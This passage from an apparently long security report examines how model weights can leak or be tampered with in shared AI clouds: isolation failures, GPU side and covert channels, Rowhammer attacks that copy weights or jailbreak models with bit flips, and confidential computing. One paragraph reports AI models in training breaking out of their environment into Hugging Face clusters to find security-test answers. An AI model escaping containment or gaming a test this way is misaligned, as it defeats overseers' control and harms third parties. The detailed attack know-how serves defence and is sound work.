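These tests are good evidence that isolation fails in commercial AI clouds, but weak evidence of how often. Nanos and colleagues describe individual cases without naming the providers involved, although they identify Azure and CoreWeave in comparisons of software versions. The providers had supplied clusters for a rating, so they were not a random sample. SemiAnalysis sells research on this industry and benefits from attention to its ratings. But a provider that expects a rating has good reason to prepare its machines well, which makes the basic errors harder to dismiss.

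### Are these mistakes or limits of sharing?

The provider with the cross-tenant flaw was using software from vCluster, which gives each tenant a separate control system for its containers. vCluster's *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) attributes the flaw to outdated software and a setup that the company's own documentation advises against. The provider had put several tenants on shared servers, whereas vCluster recommends "private nodes", meaning separate servers or virtual machines for each tenant. vCluster has a product to defend, but its account is supported by the fix, which consisted mainly of upgrading the software and following the company's recommendations.

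So this compromise was avoidable, as were the others that SemiAnalysis reported, because the testers looked only for known problems. The tests therefore reveal little about well-run clusters, since a provider could have passed every check and still had a flaw that nobody had published.

vCluster itself concedes that every isolation layer has a history of vulnerabilities. Before NVIDIA released its fix for the 2024 toolkit flaw, even a cluster with perfect settings and every available update was vulnerable. Even heavily tested isolation software can keep such flaws for years. Google's Chrome team recently described one that had survived for 13 years in the browser's sandbox, the barrier that is supposed to confine hostile web pages.

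Once a flaw becomes public, the operator has to install the fix before an attacker exploits the flaw. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first confirmed attack has fallen sharply since 2018. Only a handful of the providers that SemiAnalysis tested had an automated system for following security bulletins, and most of the others updated their software monthly or less often. Updates are easier in serving, where an operator can take a few copies of the model offline at a time. During training, restarting a few machines holds up the whole run, which gives the operator a reason to delay updates.

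AI may further shorten the time available. In July 2026, OpenAI models in training broke out of the company's research environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. According to Nanos and colleagues, the intrusion into Hugging Face began on 9 July, and by 11 July the models had administrator control of several clusters. Hugging Face detected them on 13 July. Its clusters lacked a rule to reject containers configured to run with dangerous privileges, so this too was partly a configuration error. But the attackers were AI agents looking for the answers to a security test, and they could keep rebuilding their tools during the attack.

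In August, SemiAnalysis found no clear rise in published flaws across five programs that AI clusters depend on, including Kubernetes and NVIDIA's driver. By 30 November, it was warning that counts of published flaws were rising and describing neoclouds and companies that serve models as targets (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026, *Cybersecurity Monday*). It listed recent breaches at Lightning AI and Fireworks, and the Fireworks breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. It did not give the causes, so these breaches are not evidence that one tenant broke into another's environment.

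Bare metal removes the shared kernel and hypervisor, which is one reason frontier developers prefer it, but the tenant is still exposed to whatever previous users did to the machine. Guo and Tomlinson warn that a customer with full control of a server could attack the firmware that starts it, and that changes to this firmware can survive a disk replacement. They also mention data left in GPU memory after a job ends. A careful operator therefore has to reinstall or check the firmware, reset the network card and clear the accelerators each time a machine changes tenants. This happens only at the start and end of a long training run, but serving capacity may change tenants every day, which gives the operator more chances to miss a step.

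Buyers have little to judge an operator's security practice against. Guo and Tomlinson found a lack of established standards for AI data centre security. The software security foundation OWASP has a top-ten list of risks for neoclouds and AI data centres, and Lava Labs published its own in 2026. Lava Labs ranks unsafe tenant isolation and hardware reuse third, behind compromised firmware and network weaknesses. According to Lava Labs, its top five risks all occur below the operating system, where they are hard to detect and can affect a whole cluster. Operators can use such lists to decide what to check, but the lists do not measure how well any particular cloud performs.

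A cloud can probably stop a tenant who relies on published flaws if it gives each customer separate virtual machines or whole servers, keeps its software current and cleans the hardware thoroughly between customers. A tenant who knows of an unpublished flaw in the hypervisor, the firmware or a network card may still get through, and states are the attackers most likely to know of one. Even in a correctly configured cloud, some signals pass between tenants that share a chip or a server.

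None of these layers protects the weights from the operator, who controls them all. On one of the clusters that SemiAnalysis tested, the provider had a single key that gave full administrator rights on every server. Anyone who stole that key, or bribed an employee who could use it, could have bypassed the isolation between tenants.

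## Side channels between tenants on GPUs and other accelerators

Side channels between tenants come from the normal operation of shared hardware, so they can remain even when an operator has installed every update and set every permission correctly. Researchers have found them at every degree of sharing, from tenants on a single GPU to tenants on separate GPUs in one server. Observers in these experiments usually learned which program a neighbour was running or how much text its model was producing, and none obtained a model's weights.

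### Why shared hardware reveals activity

A cache has little room, so when one tenant's program loads new data, the chip removes older data, which may belong to another tenant. The second tenant's next read of the removed data takes longer. By timing its own reads, the second tenant can work out that a neighbour has been active without seeing the neighbour's data.

Address-translation buffers leak in much the same way. Programs use virtual memory addresses, which the hardware must convert to physical ones. A full conversion is slow, so the chip keeps recent results in a small buffer, where one tenant's entries push out another's.

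Links and memory controllers leak information through congestion. When two tenants send data over the same link at once, each slows the other down. The delay ends when the traffic stops, so an observer has to measure it while the data is moving. A cache or translation buffer, by contrast, holds a trace for a while. Power and temperature sensors typically measure the whole chip, so a tenant allowed to read them sees the combined effect of its own work and its neighbours'.

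Large language models are easy to recognise because their computation is regular. A model first processes the whole prompt and then generates one token at a time, repeating the same steps for each token. A longer answer extends this pattern, and the number and size of the model's layers change its shape.

Weights are much harder to obtain this way. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) notes that researchers have studied side channels mostly in cryptographic hardware, where the secret is a short key. A model may have billions of weights, so a faint signal that reveals a key in a few minutes may reveal only the model's general structure.

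### Tenants who take turns on one GPU

NVIDIA's virtual GPU software lets several virtual machines share one GPU by taking turns of a few milliseconds. *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks* (Jin, Guo and Zhang, NDSS 2026) tested this software on an A10, a GPU that Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent rent out in this way. Tenants never run at the same moment, so they can't learn about each other from congestion, but the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) still holds traces of the previous tenant's work when the next turn begins. To observe those traces, an attacker needed only an ordinary virtual machine on the same GPU, without special privileges or a software flaw.

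Jin and colleagues recorded these traces while a neighbouring virtual desktop opened web pages. After training on recordings of 100 websites, their classifier named the right one 91% of the time. It identified 44 of the sites every time and the two hardest in 45% of attempts. In a second test, the traces revealed where an opponent was hiding in the video game Counter-Strike 2. NVIDIA decided the leak was "not a bug" and allowed publication in March 2025, but said its newer designs would isolate the buffer better.

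Neither victim was an AI model, so this is only indirect evidence about model serving. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) did target AI models. They read an A40 GPU's power and temperature sensors about seven times a second for two minutes, which any ordinary user of the machine could do. From these readings they identified a language model's family with 95% accuracy and a vision model's with 91%. They could also infer the number of layers and attention heads (the parallel units a model uses to relate words to each other). The largest of the eight public language models they tested had about 3 billion weights.

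Chaudhuri and colleagues describe a threat in which the victim and the observer have separate MIG partitions, but the A40 does not support MIG, so their results do not show that the attack works across partitions. NVIDIA's reply still suggests that the risk is real. The company said operators should switch off sensor readings in security-sensitive settings, such as MIG and confidential computing.

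Timing can also reveal how a neighbour has configured its software. *PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) inferred a private approval setting of an AI agent on a shared A100, although the measurements roughly tripled the agent's response time.

### MIG partitions

NVIDIA introduced MIG in 2020 to prevent interference between users of one GPU. Each partition gets its own sections of the second-level cache and its own route to memory. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) reports NVIDIA's claims that work in different partitions does not interfere in this cache, and that the company's confidential computing, which MIG is meant to support, mitigates cache attacks.

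Gu and colleagues tested the first claim on an H100 and found it partly true. A program in one partition could not push another partition's data out of the cache, which rules out the usual cache attacks. But certain operations that keep memory accesses in order affected the whole chip and slightly delayed some reads in other partitions.

This matters for AI because the GPU performs such an operation every time it starts a kernel, a small program that carries out one step of a computation. Answering a single prompt with GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, took about 19,000 kernel starts. An observer in another partition could track the timing of these starts using only an ordinary account and the GPU's clock.

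For the main experiment, Gu and colleagues made 300 three-second recordings of each of 20 public language models. Their classifier identified the model with an average F1 score of 94%, a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. When GPT-Neo generated 30 to 100 tokens, they could determine the exact number 97.4% of the time. They could also estimate prompt length for some models, but not for Llama 3.2 1B, which processed its prompts too quickly.

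These figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. The classifier chose among models that the attacker had already run and recorded, but an outsider could not run a covered model whose weights are secret. Each model also answered one request at a time. If it had answered requests in groups, as busy services do, the observer could have seen a set of output lengths but not reliably matched them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that MIG customers tend to run small services with few users, where single requests are common. Other tenants on the same GPU would add noise, although two busy neighbours cut the capacity of a covert channel based on the same signal by only about half.

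The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, starting a kernel did not produce the signal, so the attack on language models failed, but two cooperating programs could still communicate. NVIDIA's newer version of MIG therefore leaks more in ordinary use than the first version. The results were the same across driver versions from August 2024 to July 2025.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA on 30 June 2025. The company acknowledged the report, asked them to delay publication for three months, and lifted the embargo on 13 October. The researchers also told AMD, whose MI300X has a similar partitioning feature, but they had no AMD hardware to test.

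They could not test MIG together with confidential computing either, because NVIDIA had not yet released the driver for that combination. A developer should not assume that adding confidential computing closes the channel, because it encrypts data and restricts access to it, while the observer in these experiments only timed access to its own data and never read the neighbour's.

### Linked GPUs

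Inside a server, GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied NVLink's first two generations, using P100 GPUs in a local server and V100 GPUs rented from Google. An observer could learn about traffic on a link by timing their own transfers or by reading counters that record how much data has passed.

In the first set of tests, both programs ran in the same system but on different GPUs. The victim ran one of 18 programs, which were eight molecular simulations and ten neural networks in training. With two GPUs, timing alone identified the program with a score of about 83% on the P100 and 97% on the V100. With eight GPUs, the scores were 82% on the P100 and 73% on the V100. Adding the counters raised most of these scores.

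Zhang and colleagues then set up two virtual machines with two GPUs each. A link connected the two pairs, but neither machine was using it. The counters in one machine still rose and fell with the traffic inside the other, and the researchers used them to identify which of 50 cartoon characters the neighbour was rendering, with a score of 89%. They had created both virtual machines inside one server they rented, so the test shows that the hardware can leak information between virtual machines, but not that Google would place two customers on the same server in this way.

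The leak between virtual machines depended on the counters because the observer could not cause delays by sending traffic over the neighbour's links. NVIDIA released a driver update in 2019 with an option to restrict access to the counters. The option offers little protection on clouds that let tenants choose their own driver version, as the large ones do.

Both GPUs are several generations old, and Zhang and colleagues did not test the switches that connect GPUs in later systems. Their study is still useful because it includes training. A frontier training run usually fills its servers, so another tenant would rarely share these links. However, newer NVLink systems also connect GPUs across a whole rack, and *CloakLM* warns about other tenants' GPUs on the same NVLink network. A tenant who rents whole servers should therefore ask whether the NVLink network extends beyond them.

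### Separate GPUs in one server

If an operator rents out the six GPUs that the terabyte model leaves free in its two servers, the tenants share the servers' main memory but no GPU. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that sharing main memory is enough for a side channel.

GPUs read and write the server's main memory, and each transfer may require address lookups in tables stored there. If two GPUs share a memory controller, one GPU's transfers and lookups delay the other's reads. An observer can detect these delays by timing reads of its own data, without special privileges, a link between the GPUs or access to the model's API. Song and colleagues found the effect on three machines with recent NVIDIA workstation and server cards, including across container and user-account boundaries.

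The delay depended mainly on how many different pages of memory the victim touched, and much less on the amount of data. It almost disappeared when the researchers switched off address translation for the GPUs, which suggests that the translation lookups caused it. On a server with two processors, the victim lengthened the observer's reads by 336 nanoseconds when they shared a memory controller, but by only 0.3 nanoseconds when they used different ones.

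Song and colleagues tested five language models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Whenever they could tell where one of a neighbour's answers ended and the next began, they ranked the answers by length almost perfectly (correlation 0.99). They could separate the answers for six of nine newly started copies of the three larger models. They could sometimes also detect refusals, because some models refuse in few words. Accuracy in detecting refusals reached 95.5% for the smallest model and 65% and 82% in two of three runs of the largest. Refusal detection failed for Mistral-7B, which seldom refused and answered most of the problematic prompts at full length.

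All these victims had to move data to main memory constantly, as happens when a model does not fit in the GPU's own memory. Song and colleagues also tested vLLM, a widely used serving program, with an add-on that stores intermediate results in main memory. They tried four increasingly heavy workloads and never did better than chance. They suspect that vLLM's short bursts of traffic put too little average load on the memory. On the systems that did leak, answers less than about a second apart merged into one signal.

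A busy service that keeps its model entirely in GPU memory would therefore probably reveal little through this channel. Training is less certain, because Song and colleagues name the writing of large checkpoints as a source of the steady traffic that leaks but did not test it. They plan to inform hardware and cloud companies but had not reported doing this when the paper appeared, so there is no vendor response yet.

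### Users who share one model

An attacker can exploit some side channels without running a program on the same hardware. Serving software often saves the intermediate results for a prompt so it can answer faster when another prompt begins with the same words. If users share these saved results, the time to the first token can reveal whether somebody recently sent a similar prompt. Song and colleagues cite several studies that recovered parts of other users' inputs this way, including one that reconstructed prompts in a system that looks up documents before it answers.

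This is a risk to users' privacy, not to the weights. Even a developer that owns all its servers has this problem if its users share a cache. The developer can give each user or customer a separate cache, but it must then process common prompt openings again for each one.

### What leaked, and what did not

| What the observer learned | Best published results from tenants on GPUs | Largest language model tested |
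|---|---|---|
| Which model or program was running | 94% across MIG partitions (Gu and colleagues); up to 98% over a shared link (Zhang and colleagues) | Between 1 and 3 billion weights |
| Architecture | Layers and attention heads from power and temperature (Chaudhuri and colleagues) | About 3 billion |
| Users' inputs and outputs | Exact output length in 97% of cases (Gu and colleagues); refusals with up to 95.5% accuracy (Song and colleagues) | 14 billion |
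| Weights | None | – |

Of these results, the architecture is the most useful to a thief, who needs it to run stolen weights. It also helps an attacker without the weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues used the leaked details to build substitutes for vision models, then used the substitutes to design misleading images, which fooled the original models 93% of the time.

The empty last row is encouraging, but it covers only GPUs. Mohammadi and colleagues report that attacks on processor caches have recovered both the parameters and the architecture of convolutional networks, an older and usually smaller type of model. They also list a full recovery of models from reprogrammable chips by power analysis. The row is empty partly because the GPU studies mostly aimed to identify programs or measure their activity. A few detailed reports of failed attempts to extract weights would be better evidence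 than the absence of successful ones.

### Weight recovery from electromagnetic signals

Every chip emits faint radio waves that depend on the numbers it processes, and researchers with physical access to a GPU have used these waves to recover weights. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) placed a probe directly above the exposed chip of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots, while it ran a two-layer neural network. They recovered all 288 weights of the first layer by comparing the signals with predictions for every possible value of a weight.

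This typically took 100,000 to 300,000 recordings, and about 10,000 in the best reported case. The attackers also chose the network's inputs and set most of them to zero, so that only one unknown weight affected each result. They could not do this with a language model, because it first converts each word into a fixed list of numbers.

In a second experiment, Horvath and colleagues placed an antenna one metre from an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, with a pane of glass in between. The GPU was running Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. They assumed they already knew seven weights in a group of eight and searched for the last one among 5,106 possible values. After 2 million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one of the three parts of the model they tested, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They describe the result as a proof of concept with limited practical use.

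An attacker who did not know the other seven weights would have to consider up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. For a model with a trillion weights, that is roughly 2 × 10²⁵ combinations, and the attacker would have to compare each one with thousands of signals. Horvath and colleagues point out that an attacker may not need every weight. Many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and only those are secret. This shortcut does not work against a covered model whose weights are all secret.

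Another tenant cannot carry out such an attack, because it requires an antenna in the data centre. The operator's technicians or a state with physical access could bring one, but they also have more direct methods. *CloakLM* describes an earlier attack called Hermes, in which a device on the connection between processor and GPU captured enough traffic to reconstruct a neural network without loss. Extracting the weights from radio signals is slower, although an antenna is easier to hide than a device inside the server.

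### How fast covert channels are

A malicious program on the model's side could use some of these signals as a covert channel to send the weights themselves. The published speeds roughly indicate how long that would take.

| Shared part | Published rate | 1 terabyte | 10 gigabytes | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between GPUs (Zhang and colleagues) | 70.6 kilobits per second | 3.6 years | 13 days | Under 0.01 seconds |
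| MIG partitions on an H100 (Gu and colleagues) | 1.57 kilobits per second | 160 years | 1.6 years | 0.2 seconds |
| Main memory of one server (Song and colleagues) | 20 bits per second | 12,700 years | 127 years | 13 seconds |

Nearly 5% of the bits sent over the link are wrong, and correcting them would lengthen the transfer from 3.6 years to about five. Zhang and colleagues measured the link's rate between programs in the same system and did not report a covert channel between virtual machines. Song and colleagues reached 50 bits per second with few errors, but sending the terabyte at that rate would take about 5,000 years.

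None of these channels is practical for stealing the terabyte model, and during training the weights would change long before the transfer ended. The 10-gigabyte column matters more for MIG, because a partition only has room for a small model. A year and a half is a long time for the same copy of the model and the same malicious program to stay in place, but it is not impossible if the model remains in service.

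Encryption keys are a more serious problem because all three channels can send one in seconds. A program on the model's side that can read the key could leak it to a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from storage. Developers should therefore keep the keys out of reach of the serving software, for instance in a separate security chip.

The table gives the speeds researchers have reached, but higher speeds may be possible. The kind of limit on leakage Lampson suggested requires an upper bound for each channel and for all channels combined, and none of these studies provides either.

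### TPUs and Trainium

The experiments on shared accelerators described above all used NVIDIA GPUs. Mohammadi and colleagues mention TPUs only briefly, as an example of custom chips that may leak information through power use and electromagnetic signals. The studies of custom hardware they discuss mostly concern reprogrammable chips, and they do not discuss Amazon's Trainium in this context.

This probably has more to do with access than with safety. Chaudhuri and colleagues and *CloakLM* cite estimates that NVIDIA has around 90% of the market. Anyone can buy NVIDIA's GPUs and take them apart, but Google and Amazon offer their chips mainly through their own clouds, where an outside researcher cannot attach a probe or change the host's settings.

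Some of the causes are not specific to NVIDIA. Song and colleagues expect their channel to exist on any platform where devices look up addresses in tables in the server's main memory, although they have not tested this. But a channel between tenants requires them to share hardware, so if a cloud rents out TPUs or Trainium chips only as whole servers, most of the channels described here cannot arise. A developer should ask the operator whether tenants share servers rather than rely on the lack of published attacks.

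### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to stop tenants from reading sensors and counters, as NVIDIA advises. This would block the attack of Chaudhuri and colleagues, which depends on sensor readings. Limiting how often tenants can read the counters is not enough. When Zhang and colleagues limited the link counters to one reading per second, they still identified the right character with a score above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing. Blocking the counters entirely does little against timing attacks, since they reached 83% from timing alone when both programs ran in the same system. Removing precise clocks is not a full solution either, because legitimate programs need them and an attacker can build a substitute.

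Careful placement of tenants is more effective against the channel through main memory. Assigning tenants to different memory controllers reduced the delay that Song and colleagues measured by a factor of about a thousand. This requires a server with more than one controller and limits which GPUs the operator can rent to each tenant. Song and colleagues did not measure what this costs.

Tenants can also hide their own activity. Song and colleagues had the victim constantly access an extra 256 megabytes of memory, so that light and heavy work looked alike. Even an observer who had adapted to this defence fell from 96% accuracy to 47%, no better than guessing. With 64 megabytes, the observer still reached 70%. The extra traffic uses memory bandwidth, but the researchers did not measure how much it slows a real service.

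For MIG, Gu and colleagues suggest that a victim rent a second partition and use it to produce random noise. On a GPU with seven equal partitions, this would take up a seventh of the chip. They also suggest combining a model's many short kernels into fewer long ones, which leaves less of a timing pattern to observe but requires a lot of engineering. They report no measured overhead for either possible defence.

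Better hardware could remove some channels. Jin and colleagues recommend translation buffers that reserve a section for each tenant or fill their entries at random. An update cannot add either feature to existing GPUs. NVIDIA could instead change its software to clear the buffer after each program's turn, but Jin and colleagues expect this to be too slow for commercial use, because each program would have to rebuild its entries every few milliseconds.

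*CloakLM* addresses a different attacker, who can already copy raw memory or record traffic inside the server. Serving software normally stores a model's weights in long, orderly blocks, which makes such a copy easy to interpret. The proposed software shuffles the layers, scatters their pages across the GPU's memory and disguises transfers from the CPU to the GPU. The paper reports nearly normal speed with Llama and Qwen models, and presents the method as a way to make theft of the weights harder, not as a guarantee of secrecy. The weights remain unencrypted in memory, and anyone who takes over the host can read the map that shows where each piece is stored.

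Renting whole servers gives more protection than any of these measures, because no other tenant then uses the same GPU, translation buffer or main memory. It also stops another tenant from altering data in shared memory. It is the more dependable choice for a covered model, because each narrower defence closes one known channel, and researchers found two of the channels described here in hardware that was meant to isolate tenants.

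## Memory faults one tenant can cause in another's data

A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge, in cells arranged in rows. If a program accesses some rows often enough, charge leaks from neighbouring rows and some of their bits flip. Researchers first reported this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory in 2014, and a team at the University of Toronto first produced it on a separate graphics card (GPU) in 2025. Within about a year, the published GPU attacks went from corrupting a model's answers to copying its weights, and then to taking over a server with error-correcting memory switched on.

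### From a flipped bit to full access

Unlike side channels, which let a tenant observe its neighbours, Rowhammer lets it change data it has no permission to write. The military integrity rules forbid such changes, but a component that checks every write can't stop them, because Rowhammer alters a row without writing to it.

A few wrong bits in a model's weights can ruin its answers or remove its safeguards. *PrisonBreak*, a study the Toronto team cites, jailbroke language models with at most 25 targeted bit flips. An attacker might therefore make a covered model answer dangerous requests without stealing it.

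Memory faults can also corrupt access rights. A GPU keeps page tables, which list the parts of memory each program may use, in the same memory as the tenants' data. A flipped bit in one of these tables can give a program access to memory that belongs to someone else. The hardware still enforces the recorded permissions, as Bell and LaPadula's rules assume, but the recorded permissions are wrong.

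### Attacks on GPUs in 2025 and early 2026

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) published the first of these attacks as *GPUHammer*. They targeted an RTX A6000, a workstation card that clouds also rent out, and flipped bits in its GDDR6 graphics memory. Their code, running with ordinary user privileges, produced 8 flips across four memory banks (sections of a memory chip), but a single flip was enough to cut a neural network's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The card's error correction was off, and NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn it on.

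Three more attacks became public in April 2026. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards and found flips in 16 of 17 RTX A6000s, so the Toronto team's card was not unusual in being vulnerable. The number of flips ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte. Starting from a program without special privileges, they were able to read and change everything in both the GPU's memory and the server's main memory, in an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials.

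The second attack, GeForge, caused 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and gave similar access, according to the security blog Schneier on Security. Both GeForge and GDDRHammer could take over the server only if its IOMMU was off. This hardware limits which parts of main memory a device may reach, and the blog's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that it is off by default in BIOS settings.

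The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked even with the IOMMU on because it also exploited flaws in NVIDIA's driver. On an A6000, it took about three hours of preparation for each usable bit flip, then less than 20 seconds to gain access to the card's entire memory. The attack then gained full administrator (root) rights on the host.

They also copied another user's model weights, which none of the side-channel studies had done. The models came from four public families and had about 7 billion weights each. Copying the roughly 16 gigabytes took a minute and a half, about 20,000 times as fast as the fastest covert channel in the previous section. At that speed, copying the terabyte model would take just over an hour and a half, but the model would fill at least 21 such cards and the attacker would need access to all of them.

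Lin and colleagues then altered one instruction in NVIDIA's GPU math software, which cut the accuracy of five image models to about 0.1%. Checking the weights would not have revealed the fault, because they were intact. In another test, the researchers recovered a secret key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges, although each key stayed in GPU memory for less than a millisecond. This is another reason to keep the keys that protect stored weights off the GPU.

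Error correction was off in all these *GPUBreach* tests. The researchers ran the complete attack with real bit flips on only one card and had to simulate the flips on two other GPUs. Having error correction off is still realistic, since they found two cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. Google paid them a $600 bounty, and NVIDIA said it might update its security notice.

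### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that reveal errors. On these cards it can correct one wrong bit in each block of 16 bytes and detect two. Three wrong bits may look like a single error, and the hardware then changes a fourth bit and reports the error as corrected.

ECC was enough to stop the earlier attacks because they caused so few flips. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for *GPUHammer*, and about 378,000 on the A5000. Across four card models with ECC off, it found 387 blocks with two wrong bits and two blocks with three.

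They then turned on ECC in their own A6000 and tested four banks. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it mishandled without reporting. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. An attack that caused about one such error an hour, with each recovery taking about 20 minutes, would make a cloud server unavailable for more than a fifth of the day.

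Lin and colleagues also obtained root on the host with ECC on. The attack worked even with the IOMMU enabled when it used the silent error, but only with the IOMMU disabled when it used the detected errors. Preparation took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes. Without ECC, the whole attack on the same card took 1.1 minutes.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gives root access on all four GPU models with ECC on. The GPUThor paper shows this only for the A6000, in a machine with no other tenants. The other three models were in a cloud that did not let customers enable ECC.

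ECC therefore makes the attack much slower, but four days is still well within the several weeks that even the professional opportunist of RAND's SL2 has. Developing the attack took far more skill than such an attacker probably has. Running it may take less skill, since the researchers scheduled their code for release on 15 November 2026.

NVIDIA issued a security notice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, referred its members to the notice, warned that a driver update alone would not fully solve the problem, and told them to check that ECC and the IOMMU were on, starting with shared systems. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) reported that no patch was on the way. Both settings are worth having, but *GPUThor* bypassed them even with both on, on the one card where this was tried.

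### GDDR6 and high-bandwidth memory

The main chips for frontier training and serving, such as NVIDIA's H100 and H200, use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rather than GDDR6. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. There is much less evidence on HBM.

| Memory | Hardware tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, older workstation and consumer cards | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 and 3060 | Bit flips |
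| GDDR6, other cards of the same generation | A10, mobile RTX 3080 | No flips |
| GDDR6 and GDDR6X, next generation | L4, L40, RTX Ada workstation cards, RTX 4090 | No flips |
| HBM2 in a GPU | A30 | No flips |
| HBM2 on laboratory boards | Six chips | Bit flips |
| HBM3 in GPUs | – | No attack demonstrated |

*Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun and Osseiran, 2023) reports laboratory tests of six HBM2 chips attached to reprogrammable boards, which gave more direct control of the memory than a tenant has through a GPU. The chips varied greatly in how easily their bits flipped, and one contained an undocumented defence that tracked heavily used rows. The tests show that HBM is not immune to these bit flips, but nobody has shown that a tenant can exploit them in a data centre.

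The negative result for the A30 is weak evidence that the card is resistant. Lin and colleagues tested one gigabyte of memory with methods they had developed for GDDR6, and suggest that other cards may need more sophisticated methods. One of the A6000s that Hu and colleagues tested also showed no flips, though others did. The A6000 seemed fairly resistant in 2025, but 13 months later the same laboratory produced 7,000 times as many flips on it.

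Newer HBM has more protection. HBM3 chips correct some errors internally, and the standard includes a command that gives the memory extra time to refresh rows under heavy use. But Hu and colleagues point to *Phoenix*, a successful attack on DDR5 main memory, which also corrects errors inside the chip. The hardware a developer rents may also lack a protection that its standard includes. Hu and colleagues note that processors using DDR5 don't issue the refresh command, even though the DDR5 standard provides for it.

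NVIDIA's warning covers more than GDDR6. According to *GPUBreach*, the company's notice says that several GPU generations may be affected, including Hopper (the H100's generation) and its successor, Blackwell. All the GPU attacks described here were on NVIDIA hardware, so they don't show whether TPUs or Trainium are vulnerable.

### Which tenants are exposed

All of these attacks require the attacker to run a program on the GPU, so users who only send text to a shared model can't carry them out. Tenants are most exposed when their containers share one GDDR6 card, either by taking turns or by running at the same time. *GPUBreach* works in both arrangements if ECC is off. It does not work when virtual machines take turns through NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, because that setup disables a memory feature the attack needs.

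Lin and colleagues list the risk for MIG partitions as unknown because MIG mostly runs on server chips with HBM, where they had no bit flips to work with. They also list the risk as unknown for confidential computing, whose memory encryption might limit what an attacker can do with a flipped bit.

Tenants with separate GPUs in one server are safer, since bit flips in one card's memory do not damage data in another's. But if they use containers on a common operating system, an attacker who gains root there controls the driver for every GPU in the machine, including those that hold a neighbour's model. If each tenant has a separate virtual machine and driver, the attacker would still have to get past the hypervisor. The published attacks on GPUs start from an ordinary program and do not demonstrate that step. The tenants also share the server's main memory, where Rowhammer attacks have a longer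 history, including on servers with ECC.

A bare-metal server has no other tenants, but a hostile program inside the developer's own software could still use Rowhammer to read weights it has no permission to open. A GPU also has only a small stock of spare memory rows to replace faulty ones, and a previous customer may have used them up. *GPUThor* exhausted one bank's spares in 18 hours, after which the card was flagged for replacement. An operator should check for this flag before renting the server to someone else.

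Training is less exposed to other tenants than serving, because a large run normally occupies whole servers that use HBM. But the damage from a successful attack could be harder to find. The developer can compare a serving copy with the original and reload it. During training there is no fixed original to compare with, so an undetected error can pass into the next checkpoint and everything built from it. Detected errors are also more disruptive in training, because they hold up the whole run. NVIDIA's A100 and later server chips limit this disruption by stopping only the affected program, which protects neighbouring programs but doesn't help a training run that is itself the target.

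### What the protections cost

On GDDR6 cards, ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory and slows work by up to 10%, which is why operators leave it off. These losses are small enough to accept on a shared machine, and a developer should refuse to put a covered model on a shared GDDR6 card without ECC. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

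NVIDIA could block some of these attacks through software. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver keep page tables physically apart from users' data, and that it check everything the GPU sends before acting on it. The first change would make it much harder to turn a flipped bit into access to other users' memory, and the second would close *GPUBreach*'s route to the host. They did not measure how either change would affect performance, but they estimate that restricting small memory pages, which the attack relies on, would make some transfers between processor and GPU take up to 256 times as long.

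Neither software change would stop the bit flips, so another tenant could still corrupt weights. Preventing that requires memory that counts how often each row is used and refreshes adjacent rows before their bits flip, or stronger error correction that takes up more space. Operators can't add either to cards they already own, which is one more reason for a developer to rent whole servers.

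## How confidential computing protects weights from the host

A developer that rents whole servers does not share them with other tenants, but the cloud operator still runs them. Confidential computing is meant to stop the operator from reading the servers' memory. The processor runs the tenant's software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts that area's memory with a key that the operator's software cannot obtain. The operator can still switch the server off.

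Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes three parties in serving a model: its owner, the user who supplies the data, and the provider of the computers. For a covered model on rented hardware, the owner is the developer and the provider is the cloud operator, who should be able to run the model without reading its weights. NVIDIA has published a sequence of steps for doing this on its GPUs, and who could read the weights changes during the sequence.

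### From encrypted file to running model

The developer encrypts the weights, builds and signs the software image that will run them, and sets the conditions under which that image can receive the decryption key. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the key goes to a separate key-management system. The operator's staff can copy the encrypted weights from storage, but only the developer and the administrators of the key system could read them.

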